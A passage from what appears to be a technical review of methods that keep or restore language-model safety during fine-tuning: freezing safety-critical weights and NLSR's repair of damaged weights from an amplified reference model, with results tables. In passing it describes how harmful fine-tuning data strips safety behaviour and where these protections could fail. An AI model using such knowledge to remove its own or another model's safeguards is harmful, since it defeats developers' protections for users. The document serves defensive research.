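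The main comparison doesn't include training all the weights, so it can't show how much accuracy a developer loses by training only 10% of them. The tasks were also fairly easy to learn this way. A harder task, such as learning a new language, might require changing weights that this method freezes.

Freezing only a small set of important weights may not be enough to preserve safety during further training. Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that attackers could still remove safety by fine-tuning when the safety-critical weights stayed fixed, presumably because the other weights can learn a different way to produce harmful answers. Safety Preserving Adaptation leaves far fewer weights free to change, but Qi and colleagues tested it on ordinary training data without harmful answers.

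The models in these tests also had only their original safety training. To protect a patch, a developer would need to compute ESI again on the patched model, because the patch may have made previously unimportant weights important. If the patch changed only the top 1% of weights by ESI, training only the lowest 10% of the same ranking would leave every patched weight unchanged. The inputs to those weights could still change, so the developer would need to test the patch again.

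### Restoring damaged weights afterwards

A company that lets customers fine-tune its model may not want to restrict their training. *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead repairs the model afterwards, without further training. It copies selected values from a safer reference model into the layers where fine-tuning has changed the safety weights most.

They first make the reference model. Starting from Llama-3-8B, they train one low-rank update on safe answers, $W_0$, and a safer one on preferences between answers, $W_a$. They then move further in the same direction:

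$$W_e = W_a + \beta\,(W_a - W_0)$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, a value that rose from 0.10 to 0.14 during preference training becomes 0.176 in the reference model. Yi and colleagues call this pre-amplification.

Next, they choose the safety neurons, which in this method are individual entries of the update's two matrices. They run safety examples through the reference model and find the main directions of each layer's output. They keep only the part of the update that lies along those directions and select its largest entries, usually 20% of the total.

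After the customer's fine-tuning, they compare the selected entries with the reference in each layer $j$, using a cosine similarity:

$$s_j = \frac{\langle W'_{e,j},\, W'_{t,j}\rangle}{\lVert W'_{e,j}\rVert\,\lVert W'_{t,j}\rVert}$$

Here $W'_{e,j}$ and $W'_{t,j}$ are the updates formed from the selected entries in the reference and fine-tuned models. A low similarity suggests damage, so the layer is more likely to be repaired. In a repaired layer, the selected entries take their values from the reference model, and the others keep their values from fine-tuning on the customer's data. The choice of layers is partly random, so two repairs of the same model can differ.

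#### How much safety the repair restores

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned model on 1,000 examples of SST-2, the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, with 1% to 30% of the examples replaced by harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses afterwards. SafeLoRA, the comparison method, corrects whole layers.

| Harmful share of the training data | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Average |
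|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 34.2 | 56.6 | 67.9 | 72.9 | 73.8 | 61.1 |
| SafeLoRA | 37.5 | 52.1 | 57.4 | 59.0 | 59.3 | 53.1 |
| NLSR | 8.1 | 20.4 | 27.6 | 30.5 | 27.3 | 22.8 |

After training with ten harmful examples in a thousand, the unrepaired model gave unsafe answers to about a third of the test questions. NLSR reduced this to 8.1%, and average accuracy on the film reviews stayed at about 95%. It also lowered unsafe responses from 55.7% to 19.7% after training on AGNews, and from 53.2% to 15.4% after training on GSM8K.

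Much of the improvement comes from pre-amplification, which gives the model stronger safety values than it had before. With pre-amplification, the repair lowered unsafe responses to 29.9% on AGNews and 25.1% on GSM8K, though these rates are higher than the main results for what appear to be the same settings. Without it, the repair only restored the old values and lowered unsafe responses to 44.4% and 41.5%, less than half of the reduction achieved with pre-amplification on either task.

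The repair also depends on having a good reference. When Yi and colleagues aligned the model by training on safe answers alone, NLSR lowered unsafe responses only from 53.3% to 46.6%. With each of four kinds of preference training, the rate after repair was between 17.0% and 31.9%.

Which entries were copied also mattered. With 5% harmful examples, copying randomly selected entries lowered unsafe responses from 56.6% to 46.1%, while SNIP's selection lowered them to 30.1% and NLSR's to 20.4%. Even random selection helped, perhaps because the safer values are spread through much of the reference update.

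Yi and colleagues measured unsafe responses, task accuracy and general knowledge, but not over-refusal. This omission is important because their method deliberately exaggerates safety training. Classifying film reviews gives a model little opportunity to refuse, so stable accuracy on that task doesn't show that the repaired model would still answer harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

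### If the important weights depend on the prompts

Both methods rely on a list of weights computed from particular safety data, and Li and colleagues found that such lists, including NLSR's, change with the dataset. A repair based on general harmful questions might therefore miss some of the weights that a patch for medical fraud had changed.

Yi and colleagues report more agreement. NLSR, SNIP and Wanda shared more than 60% of their selected entries in each layer, compared with about 30% for random selections of the same size. But Yi and colleagues compared different scoring methods on the same data, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that each method's selection changes when the data changes.

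The problem may be less serious for Safety Preserving Adaptation, because it trains only the lowest-ranked weights, while Li and colleagues compared the highest-ranked ones. A weight could drop out of the top 1% on a new dataset and still rank far above the lowest 10%. Qi and colleagues scored the weights on AdvBench and measured safety on two other datasets, so the protection isn't specific to the prompts used for scoring. The protection could still fail for a narrow category that AdvBench hardly covers, because a weight that matters only for that category might get a very low score.

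For NLSR, the greater danger is an out-of-date reference model. If a developer builds the reference, later patches the model against a new jailbreak, and then repairs it after a customer's fine-tuning, the repair will return any patched weight it restores to its value from before the patch. The developer would have to rebuild the reference after every patch and include prompts for that patch in the data used to select the weights.
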